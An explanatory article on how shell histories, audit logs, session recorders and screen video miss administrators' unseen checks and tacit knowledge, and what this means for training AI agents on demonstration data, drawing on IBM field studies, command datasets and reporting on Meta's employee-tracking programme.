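# What recordings of expert system administrators leave out: tacit knowledge, unseen checks and the limits of demonstration data

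## What is an unseen check, and why does it matter for training AI agents?

System administrators keep an organisation's computers running by installing software, making backups, freeing disk space and repairing what breaks. They do much of this by typing commands, which are easy to record. Developers would like to use these recordings to train AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks on a computer step by step). But a skilled administrator often makes an unseen check, which is a test done before typing, or before pressing Enter, that doesn't appear in the recording.

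Take an administrator who has to free disk space on a standby database server, a machine that keeps a running copy of the main database and takes over if the main one fails. An old database directory is filling the disk. She types:

`rm -rf "$OLD"`

Before the administrator presses Enter, she has seen from the prompt which server she is on, heard from a colleague that the backup finished, and remembered that nobody uses the directory any more. The command then deletes the directory and frees disk space. The shell history contains only one line, the delete command.

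The shell is the program that reads the commands a user types, runs them and prints the results. Before each command, it prints a prompt, a short piece of text that on many servers includes the machine's name. The shell history lists the commands the user typed, without the prompts. In her line, `rm` removes files, `-r` extends the removal to a directory and everything inside it, and `-f` turns off requests for confirmation. `$OLD` is a variable, a name that stands for the directory's location.

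The shell has no general undo command. Someone who has moved a file can move it back, because the file still exists. After `rm`, the operating system treats the file's space as free, and the server's next write may overwrite the old data. Specialists can sometimes recover pieces, but the only dependable way to restore the file is from a backup, which is why the colleague's remark mattered. The prompt mattered because administrators usually give a standby the same directory layout as the main server. The same command, typed in the wrong window, could run without error and delete something that people depend on.

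### What the line leaves out

Reading the prompt was a mental check. She compared the machine's name with the one she expected, and would have stopped if they had differed. She could have made the same comparison by typing `hostname`, which prints the machine's name. That would have been a recorded check, meaning one that appears in the recording, as would listing the directory just before deleting it. Whether a check is unseen therefore depends on what the recorder captures. Looking at a backup status page in a browser leaves nothing in a shell history but would show up in a video of the screen. A session recording, which is a replayable capture of what passed through the terminal, would include the prompt but wouldn't show whether she read it.

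The colleague's remark, by contrast, is hidden context, meaning a fact that the expert knew and acted on but that the recording does not contain. Studying the terminal more closely would not reveal it. An agent in her place could not learn the fact the way she did and would have to establish it another way, such as by querying the backup system. Her memory that nobody uses the directory falls partly into both categories, because she asked herself a question and answered it from something she had learned weeks before.

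Habits are harder to spot. Suppose she never keeps a window open on the main server while she is deleting things on the standby. On some days she might then skip checking the prompt to see which machine she is on, without much risk. Her habit protects her, but the log doesn't show it because there is no entry for a window she didn't open. An agent that copies her quick deletions while connected to forty servers at once would not have that protection.

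Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person acts on but has not stated. She could state some of it if asked, as with the backup, but perhaps not all of it.

### From recordings to an agent's habits

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the expert's action in each, which developers use to train an agent. In terminal work, a situation might be the task description plus the text on the screen so far, and the action might be the next command.

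Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn from demonstrations: developers train a model to predict the expert's next action from what the recorder captured. With language models this usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has already learned from a vast quantity of text and train it further on the demonstrations. At each step the model receives the recording up to that point and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that what the expert actually typed becomes more probable. In symbols, it tries to make this sum small:

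− Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the expert's action at step t, hₜ is everything in the recording before that action, and p is the probability the model assigns to the action given that history. If the model gave her deletion command a probability of 0.02 before training, that step adds about 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the step adds only about 0.5. After enough examples, the model produces commands like hers by default in situations that look like hers.

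In the formula, no action aₜ represents the glance at the prompt, so nothing in the sum rewards the model for making a similar comparison. The colleague's remark doesn't appear in any history hₜ either, so the model cannot learn from these data to make the deletion depend on it. Training would be exactly the same if the administrator had taken the same recorded actions without checking anything and been lucky.

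The history shows even less about decisions to wait. On another afternoon the colleague says that the backup failed, and she leaves the directory alone until the next day. She types nothing, so the history has no line for that decision. A large collection of such histories would contain the deletions she made but very little sign of those she postponed.

An agent trained on her history would not necessarily be reckless. The text from which a modern language model first learns includes many warnings about `rm -rf`, and an agent can run `hostname` in a fraction of a second. But demonstrations in which experts delete things with no visible check might weaken the caution a model already had, or might not teach it the caution that made the expert worth recording. Experiments are needed to determine how much either happens.

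### Who records work, and what they get

Demand for expert operations data has grown as agents have taken on long software tasks. When an agent only suggests a command, the person who pastes it into the terminal can still do the checking. But an agent that works through a whole database migration by itself passes many points at which an expert would have looked at something, asked someone or held off. Manuals give the commands for such work, but contain much less information about whether a particular directory on a particular server is safe to delete at a given moment. Developers have started to look for that information in workplaces.

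*Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April that Meta was installing tracking software on the work computers of its US employees. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. The column also quoted a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

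The stated purpose of the recordings was much more modest than that memo. In an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta credited AI models with technical skills like coding but complained that "they still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Keystrokes and mouse movements suit that aim well, because a keyboard shortcut consists entirely of keystrokes. They suit the administrator's case less well. Had she worked under this programme, the software would have recorded the command she typed, and a snapshot might have captured the prompt, but nothing on that list of captured data would have included a remark from the next desk.

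More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, which at first gave them no way to opt out. They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In June the company let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which opponents called insufficient. The pauses would also have made the data less useful for teaching caution, since some would presumably have fallen at moments when people were being especially careful.

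Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta paused the programme in June. In mid-September, Business Standard described it as suspended but not cancelled, with participation to be optional if Meta revives it. Meta had not said whether it ever used the data to train a model, so the episode offers no evidence about what an agent would have learned. It does show that a very large employer wanted this kind of record and went some way towards collecting it. It also shows why hidden context is awkward to collect, because the conversations in which colleagues pass on such facts are among the things staff least want an employer to record.

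Researchers can avoid part of the privacy problem by recording people who perform tasks specifically for a dataset. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to design tasks like those they would do at work, from renaming a folder to running a simulation. Annotators then carried out about 10,000 of these tasks in 87 desktop applications. The dataset contains about 55 hours of continuous screen video at 30 frames a second, with every click, drag, scroll and keystroke logged to the millisecond. The team argues that earlier collections of separate screenshots lose what happens between one action and the next. They also supply written reasoning, averaging 497 words a step.

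This is about as full a record of computer use as anyone has released. Nayak and colleagues write that "every element on screen is labeled and every action is logged", but the log doesn't include what users glance at or remember. Annotators label still images called keyframes in detail. The team takes these from the moment just before a click or some typing, because it considers that moment to match the user's "decision-making context". That seems right for choosing a menu item, but the administrator's decision depended on something a colleague had told her, which no image of her screen would have included. The tasks are also short, averaging about 20 seconds each (55 hours over 10,000 tasks), which leaves little room for slower kinds of caution, such as putting a job off until a backup is done.

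Other buyers and employers use what people write to one another. Companies that wind down failed startups help the founders sell old Slack messages and emails as AI training data, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which summarises reporting by Forbes. In China, firms have reportedly used former employees' chat histories, documents and decision patterns to train "digital workers" that carry on those employees' tasks. *When workers become 'skills'*, a commentary, discusses this practice alongside Meta's. Archives like these could hold some of what a terminal recording lacks. If the colleague had typed "backup's done" into a chat window, the archive would include that message, but someone would still have to connect it to the deletion in the shell history and know that it was the reason for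 the deletion.

Shanghai Kupas Technology sells a product based on the premise that ordinary records are not enough. Working with Tongji University, it builds collections of professional experience for agents from work records and interviews with practitioners. Its technical report, *KUPAS MASTER* (KUPAS MASTER Team, 2026), states that in the files organisations keep, "intermediate decisions go unrecorded", and that the record of a successful intervention may omit the conditions that made it work. The team compared three agents on 177 professional questions. An agent with no extra material scored 70.63, one that could search the raw records scored 79.75, and one that used the processed collection scored 89.58.

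The gap between the last two is weak support for the idea that raw records lack something practitioners can supply. The company was testing its own product, and its own platform reported the scores. The processed collection was also better organised than the raw files, which might account for much of the gain. In addition, a score on professional questions doesn't measure whether an agent would stop before an irreversible command.

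The administrator's employer would care most about stopping. Her recordings could surely help an agent learn which command frees space on a standby server. It is much less clear that they could help it learn when to leave the directory alone, or that more hours of the same kind of recording would help. Which parts of a careful expert's work can demonstration data capture, and which would it miss no matter how much was collected?

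## What do shell histories and session recordings keep, and what do they drop?

What a recording keeps or drops depends first on the recorder. The recorders below are listed roughly from least to most detailed, though one of the simpler logs keeps a fact that even a video of the administrator's screen would probably miss.

### Bash history

Most Linux servers come with the GNU Project's shell, Bash, which keeps a list of past commands in memory while it runs. According to the project's *Bash History Facilities*, the list holds the last 500 commands by default, and Bash copies it to a file when the shell exits. The copy overwrites the old file unless the user has turned on the `histappend` setting, so someone with two windows open on the same server can lose the commands from whichever window closes first. A crash can lose the whole session's history, which is why *Better Bash history*, a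 guide to these settings on sanctum.geek.nz, recommends making Bash write each line to the file immediately.

Bash adds a line to the history list only when the user presses Enter. That key runs an editing command named `accept-line`, which the GNU Project's *Commands For Manipulating The History* describes as adding the line. If the administrator had typed the deletion, noticed the wrong server name in the prompt and pressed Ctrl+C, Bash would not have saved the cancelled command, even though cancelling it is a clear sign of caution.

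Bash stores each line "prior to parameter and variable expansion but after history expansion", according to the GNU Project. Variable expansion replaces a variable such as `$OLD` with its value, so if an administrator types `rm -rf "$OLD"`, the history contains that command but not the location `$OLD` stood for. A reader could still work out the location if the administrator had typed something like `OLD=/srv/pg_old` earlier in the session, but not if a script or startup file had set the variable. History expansion replaces references to earlier commands, such as `!$`, which stands for the last word of the previous command. If the administrator had typed `ls /srv/pg_old` and then `rm -rf !$`, the history would contain `rm -rf /srv/pg_old` in full.

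The GNU Project's *GNU History Library*, which documents the code behind this list, defines an entry as three fields: the line, a timestamp and any data the program using the library may attach. There is no field for the command's output, its exit status (the number a command returns to report success or failure), the working directory or the server's name. Whoever collects the file from the server where she typed could note the server's name, but the file doesn't include it. If she had listed the directory before deleting it, the history would include the listing command but not the output she saw.

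Bash history files usually lack timestamps, because Bash writes them only if the user has set the `HISTTIMEFORMAT` variable. Without timestamps, a deletion typed two seconds after a listing looks the same as one typed the next morning, when the listing might have been out of date.

Two more variables let users filter what Bash saves. `HISTCONTROL` accepts four values, which the GNU Project defines as follows:

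- `ignorespace` drops any line that begins with a space.
- `ignoredups` drops a line identical to the one just before it.
- `ignoreboth` combines these two.
- `erasedups` removes every earlier copy of a line before saving the new one.

Dropping duplicate commands is harmless for someone who uses the history to avoid retyping, but it can hide how an administrator checked her work. One example on sanctum.geek.nz of a duplicate worth dropping is the repeated use of `du`, which reports how much space files take up, "to watch a file grow". An administrator who runs `du` six times in a row on a backup file may be waiting for it to stop growing before she does anything else. With `ignoredups`, the history keeps only one of those six commands, so it doesn't show that she kept checking.

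Bash's `erasedups` setting can remove the record of a check made before a deletion. If an administrator lists a directory, deletes it, and then repeats the same listing command to confirm that it has gone, Bash erases the first listing command from the history when it saves the second. The history then makes it look as if she deleted the directory without checking it first.

Bash leaves a command out of its history if it matches a pattern in `HISTIGNORE`. Guides commonly recommend including `ls`, which lists the contents of a directory and is one of the most ordinary ways to look before acting. For example, sanctum.geek.nz suggests `HISTIGNORE='ls:bg:fg:history'`. In *What goes into Bash history*, bewuethr (2022) argues that `ls` and its short forms aren't worth saving because they are quick to retype and mean little outside the directory where the user ran them. This is good advice for a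 history kept for reusing commands, but a history filtered this way will lack some of the user's checks if someone later treats it as a demonstration.

The loss is smaller than it appears, because a pattern must match the complete line. Putting `ls` on the list removes only the bare command, which shows the current directory, and leaves `ls "$OLD"` in the history. An administrator who lists the old directory from somewhere else therefore leaves a record of the check, but if she moves into the directory first and then types `ls`, the history omits the check even though she has looked at the same files.

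### Safeguards hidden in aliases

Users can also redefine commands with aliases. The GNU Project's *Aliases* describes an alias as a name that Bash replaces with other text when it reads a command. Many people define `rm` as `rm -i`, which asks for confirmation before removing each file. When they type `rm`, Bash runs `rm -i`, but the history shows only `rm`.

The history also lacks the user's answer, because `rm` reads it and the shell doesn't. If the user answers no, `rm` will "silently skip the file without failing", according to the GNU Project's *rm*. So a person who typed `rm notes.txt` and then answered no leaves the same line as a person who answered yes. Recording the exit status wouldn't separate the two cases, since both count as success. Behaviour cloning on this history would treat a decision not to delete as an example of deleting.

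An agent that copies a recorded `rm` command may never see the confirmation prompt that an alias added, which gave the administrator a chance to reconsider. By default, Bash ignores aliases in non-interactive shells, which programs often use to run commands. In such a shell, the same `rm` would delete the file immediately.

Aliasing `rm` to `rm -i` wouldn't have helped with the database directory. The `-f` in `rm -rf` overrides any `-i` before it, so the administrator would have seen no confirmation prompt.

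In *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, Schröder and Cito (2020) studied 2,204,199 alias definitions from configuration files that users had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most of the aliases that gave new defaults to `mv`, `cp`, `rm` and `ln` (which move, copy, remove and link files) turned on confirmation prompts as a safeguard. The argument `-i`, which turns on these prompts, appeared 70,640 times, more often than any other except the one for coloured output. But that count covers every command, including some where `-i` has nothing to do with confirmation. In `grep`, a search tool, it tells the program to ignore the difference between capital and small letters.

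The study therefore gives no figure for protected `rm` commands, and it provides even less information about administrators in particular. Schröder and Cito also warn that people copy aliases from one another, or get them with ready-made configurations, and may not know they have them. Still, protective aliases are common enough that readers can't safely assume a plain `rm` in a history was an unprotected deletion.

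### Command loggers and audit systems

A command logger sends each line to safer storage than the user's own history file. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for university classes. The logger uses `PS0`, a Bash variable that the shell evaluates after reading a command and before running it. Each entry contains the line, the time, the server's name and network address, and the working directory. The logger immediately forwards the entry to central storage.

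This fixes several faults of the plain history. The log would include the standby's name beside the administrator's command, so a model could at least learn that deletions like hers tend to happen on standbys. But since the logger acts before the command runs, it can't store the output or the exit status. Švábenský and colleagues say they also don't record edits made before Enter, uses of Ctrl+C or replies to prompts, so her change of mind halfway through a line would be lost here too.

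Linux Audit works at a lower level. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do things like open or delete a file. It logs only the calls that match rules an administrator has written. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* describes the log entry for a user's failed attempt to read a protected configuration file. The entry contains the time, the working directory, the file, the full command line and the error code. It also records the account the user first logged in with, even if she has since switched to another.

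An Audit log is plainer than a video but can be more informative. The shell replaces `$OLD` with the actual path and expands any alias before `rm` starts, so an Audit entry for the deletion would give that path and show `rm -i` where the user had typed only `rm`. If the user had answered no to the prompt, Audit would log no deletion of that file. Someone with both the shell history and the Audit log could compare what the user typed with what happened.

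However, Audit doesn't store what the terminal displayed, and it logs only what its rules cover. Red Hat gives a sample rule for file deletions and renamings. Under that rule alone, the log would include her `rm` but not an `ls` or `hostname` she ran before it. Rules that cover every program a user starts would record both, but the log would be much larger.

### Terminal output and keystrokes

Session recorders capture the text of a terminal session. Red Hat builds its session recording on tlog, an open-source program that sits between the user's terminal and the shell. According to the project's page, Scribery's *Terminal I/O logger*, tlog logs everything that passes in either direction, with timing to the millisecond.

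In a worked example from Tlog's *log format*, a user pastes `date`, which prints the date and time, and the recorder stores five characters of input, the four letters and Enter. One millisecond later it stores six characters of output, the command echoed back with a line ending. Thirty more characters, containing the date, follow after three milliseconds, and a new twenty-character prompt, `[johndoe@server ~]$` with a space at the end, appears six milliseconds after that. The recorder keeps input and output in separate fields, so an organisation can save one without the other.

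By default, tlog saves only the output. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* explains that recording the input would store every password the user typed in readable form. The output still includes ordinary commands, because the system echoes them to the screen as the user types. A program that asks for a password normally switches the echo off first, so the password never appears in the output.

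An output recording of the administrator's session would be far better than a history. It would show the prompt, with the standby's name in it, directly before the command. It would also show the contents of a listing, the reply to a confirmation prompt, and a deletion that she typed and then cancelled. The timing would preserve any pause before she pressed Enter, though a pause might not be a sign of thought. The recording would not show where `$OLD` pointed unless she had displayed the value, since `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds.

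Some sessions are never recorded, and some recordings are lost. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* warns that the root user, the account with unlimited powers over a Linux machine, can disable or bypass the recorder. Administrators often need root's powers for the commands that can do the most damage. The recorder also skips terminals opened inside the GNOME desktop, and it captures commands sent to another machine only if someone has configured recording there too. By default, the system journal stores recordings in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. A session that ended in an emergency restart might be among the most instructive, but its recording would be lost unless someone had exported it or changed the setting.

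An organisation can also record keystrokes, either by turning on input logging in tlog or by using a module named `pam_tty_audit`. According to Red Hat's *Configuring PAM for Auditing*, the module writes the exact keystrokes of chosen users to the Audit log. These include presses of the arrow keys and Tab. If the administrator had brought back last month's deletion command with the up arrow instead of typing a new one, the keystrokes would show it. But keystrokes alone can be hard to interpret, because three presses of the up arrow followed by Enter don't reveal which command ran.

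Recording keystrokes can also capture passwords. `pam_tty_audit` omits them by default, but its manual, Linux-PAM's *pam_tty_audit* (2020), describes exceptions. When a user connects to a remote server with `ssh`, the module logs everything she types there, including passwords, because it can detect only whether the local terminal's echo is off. Administrators spend much of their day in such connections. For the checks in the running example, keystrokes add almost nothing to the output, and collecting them would create a serious security risk for an employer.

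### Screen video with sound

A screen video records the terminal, the browser, the chat window and whatever else is open on the screen. A microphone could also record a colleague saying that the backup had finished.

A recording would capture the colleague's remark only if the colleague spoke within range while the recorder was running. Perhaps the administrator heard the news in the kitchen an hour before she sat down. She learned weeks earlier that nobody uses the directory, so no recording of that afternoon would contain the source of that knowledge. Video also stores text as an image, so a program has to extract the words, and anything behind another window or off the edge of the screen is lost. Permission to record sound would be hard to get. Meta's employees petitioned against a tracking programme that didn't list sound among the data it captured.

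The table shows what each of these recorders captures of the administrator's checks. The last two rows are checks that she could have made but didn't, and that would have left a record. The Audit column is for a system whose audit rules cover both deletions and program starts.

| Check or fact | Bash history | Command logger | Linux Audit | Terminal output | Output and keystrokes | Screen video with sound |
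|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server's name in the prompt | No | Name, but not the reading | No | Name, but not the reading | Name, but not the reading | Name, but not the reading |
| Heard that the backup had finished | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if said near the microphone during recording |
| Remembered that nobody uses the directory | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Knew which directory `$OLD` meant | Only if a saved line set it | Only if a logged line set it | Path, but not her knowledge of it | Only if it appeared on screen | Only if it appeared on screen | Only if it appeared on screen |
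| Kept no window open on the main server | No | No | Perhaps, from logins on both servers | Perhaps, from recordings on both servers | Perhaps, from recordings on both servers | Yes, if the video covers every screen |
| Waited a day because the backup had failed | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps the conversation |
| Could have typed `hostname` | Command only | Command only | Command only | Command and answer | Command and answer | Command and answer |
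| Could have listed the directory | Command only, unless a filter drops it | Command only | Command only | Command and listing | Command and listing | Command and listing |

Almost all records, even the poorest, keep the checks that an administrator types. When she only glances at the prompt, a better recorder saves the text she could have read, so a model can at least take the server's name into account, though training still doesn't reward the model for looking.

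### What existing datasets contain

Most of the command collections that researchers have built and described are towards the poor end of this range. Researchers used early ones to study how people use computers, or to catch intruders working from someone else's account. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (Liu and Buford, 2023) lists several. SEA has commands from 50 users, with simulated intrusions mixed in. The Greenberg collection covers 168 users of an older shell, and a set from Purdue University covers 8 people over two years. Some collections of this kind left out the commands' options, so `rm -i` and `rm -rf` were both recorded as `rm`.

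Švábenský and colleagues recorded 4,439 commands from 50 students, or roughly 89 per student, in four cybersecurity class sessions of about two hours. The students were practising attacks inside isolated copies of a small network. Nobody depended on those machines, so the students had little reason to check anything before running a command, and they weren't experts whose caution would have been worth copying.

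*SHREC* (Tonon, Caglayan and colleagues, 2024) used a month of commands from professional site reliability engineers at Huawei, who keep its online services running. The data covered 29,859 sessions from 607 users, averaging 8.3 commands and almost three minutes each. The team wanted to recommend useful commands to colleagues. The records included each command's text, time, user and business system, but not its output.

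Some checking clearly survives in these data. In one recurring sequence, an engineer displays a service's configuration file, stops the service, starts it again and displays its log. A model trained on many such sessions could learn to look at the configuration before a restart and the log afterwards. Engineers who were shown the extracted sequences recognised almost all of them as things they usually did.

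The team's cleaning would have been more likely to remove rarer checks. It removed commands with syntax errors, options that the team considered unimportant and surplus changes of directory. It also removed every command that appeared in only one session, on the assumption that such commands were mistakes or useless. This makes sense for a tool that recommends commands. But an administrator about to delete a particular directory might type a check that names it, perhaps only once in her life. The filter would remove that check, and perhaps the deletion too.

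At JPMorgan, Liu and Buford had much richer material: 90 days of recorded terminal sessions from more than 15,000 users, with prompts, commands and output mixed together. They wanted to find suspicious activity, and most of the text was noise for that purpose, so they wrote a program that located each prompt, kept the command after it and discarded the output, apart from some details such as the number of lines. They then removed commands that had produced error messages, along with traces of editing. The result was close to an ordinary shell history. It no longer included the server names that an administrator might have read in her prompts.

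They labelled a session as suspicious if it contained enough different keywords linked to known attack techniques. Attackers often begin by finding out where they are, and the keywords include `hostname`, `whoami` (which prints the name of the current account), `df` (which reports free disk space) and `lsof` (which shows what files are in use). A careful person might also run these commands before deleting a database directory. A developer who used such labels to remove suspect sessions before training an agent would probably discard some of the most cautious work in the collection.

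## How do skilled administrators check their work, and how much of it reaches the terminal?

Someone has to sit beside administrators and watch them to learn how much they check their work, because a collection of commands leaves out any checks made out of view. Researchers at IBM's Almaden Research Center did this in the early 2000s, when the company hoped to build computer systems that would configure and repair themselves. In a 2010 USENIX talk, *System Administrators in the Wild!*, a member of the team explained that nobody could automate the work without first knowing what it involved.

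In 2004 the team reported on six field studies at large service centres in Colorado, New York, Connecticut and North Carolina. Over 25 days the researchers watched 12 administrators, mainly of databases and websites. At least two researchers went on each visit, which lasted three to five days. One took notes and asked occasional questions while another filmed the screen and the office. They asked the administrators to speak aloud as they worked, and recorded about 200 hours of video. One administrator kept a diary for ten months, and 101 answered a survey about their tools and how they worked with others. By 2007 the team had made 16 visits to six sites, according to Haber and Bailey's *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*.

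The filming was useful because administrators' own reports of their activities didn't always match the video. But the sample is small, and everyone in it worked for a large organisation, where mistakes are expensive and procedures tend to be strict. People may also take more care when filmed. The team wanted to design better tools, so it concentrated on moments when the work broke down, and it published no count of checks. Its studies are good evidence of the kinds of checking that happen away from the terminal, but not of how often it happens.

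### Talking, rehearsing and copying

Christine (a pseudonym) managed databases for a computer services company whose contracts carried strong penalties for downtime. For critical operations, she worked side by side with a more experienced colleague, and each checked what the other did. Haber and Bailey report that before running a command that could damage the system, the two would ask each other "are you sure?" several times and go ahead only when both were satisfied. They did this aloud, so a recording of the terminal without audio would have missed it.

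Christine also never typed the name of a database table. Her database had 25,000 tables with eight-letter names, many of them similar, so she copied each name from the written instructions for the task and pasted it into her command. In a shell history, a pasted name looks the same as a typed one. A session recording with precise timing would probably reveal the pasting, because all eight letters arrive at once, but it wouldn't show that the name came from the instructions, which is what made the habit safe. A model trained on the commands alone would learn to produce table names itself, because nothing in its data would show that Christine copied them from a document.

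The largest check took place days earlier, on other machines. Christine's employer required her to test each change on three increasingly realistic test systems before she touched the production system, which customers were using. She might spend as much as a week on this. Barrett, Maglio and colleagues write in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* that a week of preparation may go into "the execution of a handful of commands". Administrators used the rehearsals to settle the order and wording of the commands and to get practice at solving problems. They also logged each step's output and duration to compare with the real run. If a step that had taken ten minutes in rehearsal finished in five seconds on the production system, they would have had a reason to stop.

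Unlike a spoken check, a rehearsal leaves plenty of commands behind, but they are in the histories of other servers, under earlier dates. In a collection cut into short sessions, like the one from Huawei, nothing would link Monday's failed attempts on a test server to Saturday's clean run on the real one. Saturday's session would show an expert typing a few risky commands in quick succession without hesitating, and a model trained on the data would have no way to learn that the expert had rehearsed for a week.

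Other administrators, who looked after websites and storage, rehearsed less, though they still tried proposed changes on a test system first. Bill, a web administrator whose most complex application took 300 to 400 steps to install, did much of his thinking beforehand, while writing the commands into a text file. During the permitted hours, he copied them across one at a time.

Some precautions kept commands out of an administrator's history altogether. Barrett and colleagues describe a database administrator who had a small job to do on a test system during a lull in a critical task. She asked a colleague to do it because she was worried about typing a command into the wrong console. The worry was reasonable, since the mistake was familiar enough for one group of administrators to joke that it had a standing award for whoever had made it most recently.

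### Two and a half hours of troubleshooting

In *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration*, Maglio, Kandogan and Haber closely time one session. George, a web administrator, had to add a second copy of a web server program outside his customer's firewall (a filter on network traffic) and connect it to a server inside that checked users' identities. He created the copy without trouble, but the next step produced an error message about an unreachable server, with no indication of which one. The paper follows the next two and a half hours, which eventually involved eight people.

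George spent about 90% of the session communicating with other people (44% by phone, 23% by instant message and 22% face to face). He spent 6%, or about nine minutes, at the command line and 3% in a web browser.

These figures come from a single episode of diagnosis, in which George was trying to find out why something didn't work in a task that was new to him, so they don't show that recordings miss nine-tenths of administrators' caution. An administrator deleting a directory she knows well might not talk to anyone. More than a fifth of the communication time in George's case was also spent arranging how to communicate, such as exchanging email addresses, rather than checking. The ten-month diary, which also comes from one person, is less extreme. Its writer worked with others about half the time on technical tasks. Meetings made up 23% of his recorded tasks, planning 21% and testing 6%.

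Programs exchange traffic through numbered ports, and the firewall in George's case let each of the relevant ports carry traffic in only one direction. George misunderstood the port option in the command that created the new copy. He gave it port 7137, which was open for incoming traffic, but the option needed a port open for outgoing traffic. Creating the copy again with port 7236 fixed the problem.

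The fix changed one port number in one command. George's command history would show that change but not the argument that led to it. A colleague in the next office, who had his own access to the servers, saw in the configuration and logs where the connection was failing. He told George by instant message to use the other port. George refused, and refused again after the colleague pasted in the commands he had run as evidence. George gave in only when the colleague told him by telephone that they had both misunderstood how the system worked. A few minutes later, George's explanation of the repair to the project's architect was still muddled, so even asking him that afternoon would not have produced a reliable reason to store with the command.

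### Checks that the terminal keeps in part

Other checks do appear in the terminal as commands. Christine once had to free disk space on a production server by moving tables to a different file system, a job similar to deleting an old database directory. She had never done it, so her colleague Mike helped, using notes and scripts from the last time he had. At several points the notes included an instruction such as "Check that the tables were created properly", but no command for doing so.

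The notes left the method to the administrator. When the researchers asked about this, the administrators said this was where people would "show their stuff", because errors called for ingenuity. A recording of Christine's query and its answer would still not include her idea of what a badly created table looks like. That knowledge affects the recording only when the answer is wrong and she acts differently because of it. A model trained on a hundred successful runs could learn to type the query and carry on regardless of the answer.

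Haber and Bailey often saw administrators scroll back through the terminal window during a long procedure to see exactly where they were and what each step had printed. Even a good session recorder would usually miss this check, because the terminal program on the administrator's own computer normally does the scrolling and sends nothing to the shell for a recorder in between to capture. A video of the screen would show it.

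The choice of tool can also be a precaution. At several points the researchers saw graphical consoles hang or display out-of-date information. A "running" light might be on only because the program that updates it had crashed. Many administrators therefore preferred to ask the system directly with a command such as `ps`, which lists the programs that are running. In the survey of 101 administrators, 81% considered command lines more trustworthy than graphical tools, and 4% thought the opposite. This preference helps anyone collecting terminal data, because the most critical work is also the most likely to pass through a terminal. The recording would include the `ps` command, but not the bad experience that led someone to use it.

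A decision to do nothing usually leaves less of a record. Aaron, a security administrator at a university, received a constant stream of automatic alerts by email and dismissed most of them based on what he knew about the machines involved. He occasionally investigated one, sometimes asking a machine's owner whether some activity was legitimate. His history would include the investigations, but not the many times he judged an alert harmless, and not the facts behind those judgements.

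One habit fell between a recorded check and an unseen one. Two database administrators, Jeanette and Bob, started their backups with cron, a program that runs commands at set times from a list in a file called the crontab. They used it because a long job started by cron keeps running even after the terminal connection closes. Jeanette would open the file, switch on the line for the backup she wanted, and set it to run shortly afterwards.

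On the day the researchers filmed her, she set the time one minute ahead and saved the file. Then she saw that she had switched on the wrong line. She had wanted an online backup, which leaves the database working, but had scheduled an offline one, which shuts it down. The two commands differed by one character (`onltape` and `ofltape`) and were almost next to each other in the file. She reopened the file, removed the command and saved it again before the minute was up. Then she ran several status commands in quick succession and, at Bob's suggestion, read the server's logs to make sure the backup hadn't started.

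Jeanette told the researchers that she usually allowed more than a minute so that she could catch such errors. The 2010 talk, which tells the same story under the names Christine and Mike, gives the method some credit. The team first thought it was crazy, but few graphical tools give people time to change their mind after starting an operation.

A shell history would contain the command that opened the crontab and the later status checks, but not the edits Jeanette made in the text editor. A recording of the terminal's output would include the editor's screen, and so the start time she chose. But it wouldn't show whether she set the start five minutes ahead to give herself time to reconsider or to get a coffee, so a model could copy the delay without learning to use it for anything.

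Survey evidence also suggests that administrators value checking their results. For *Designing Tools for System Administrators*, Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova (2008) asked 125 administrators, with an average of 12 years' experience, about the tool they used most. Those who rated a tool well on verification, roughly whether it let them confirm the results of earlier actions, also tended to rate its information highly. Logging, which was measured separately, had no significant effect. Velasquez and colleagues remark that a log of past actions may be easy to get, while a list of their outcomes is harder to produce. The survey measured opinions about tools, so it doesn't show how often the respondents verified anything.

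### Checks that experts skipped or got wrong

A bare command in an expert's history may often have a careful check behind it, but not always. In the same field studies, the same careful people made mistakes that a check should have prevented.

Christine, who wouldn't type a table name, once stopped the wrong database process. She had listed the running processes to find the ID of the one she wanted, but each entry wrapped over several lines, and she took the ID from the wrong entry. In a session recording this would look exemplary, because it would show an expert checking the list before acting. Someone selecting demonstrations for visible caution might well choose it.

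George's session contains a similar case. Nearly two hours in, a technical support worker asked him to verify which ports were in use. George ran the right command, which listed some twenty ports, including 7137, the source of the trouble. He muttered "This is the problem!", then decided that it was fine and reported only the other port, 7234. Any output recorder would have kept the command and its output, but the check failed because George interpreted the output according to his mistaken idea of the system. Maglio and colleagues know this only because their camera picked up what he said to himself.

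At other times nobody checked. In the last rehearsal of the job to free disk space, Christine accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing a script, and the script failed partway through. She and Mike believed that the script had created a faulty table, and they tried to delete it. They took the error messages to mean that they had worded the deletion command badly, so they looked up the documentation and tried many other commands, some of them risky. It took them a long time to realise that the table had never existed, which they could have seen at once by listing the tables. They were working on a test server, and restoring it took more than an hour.

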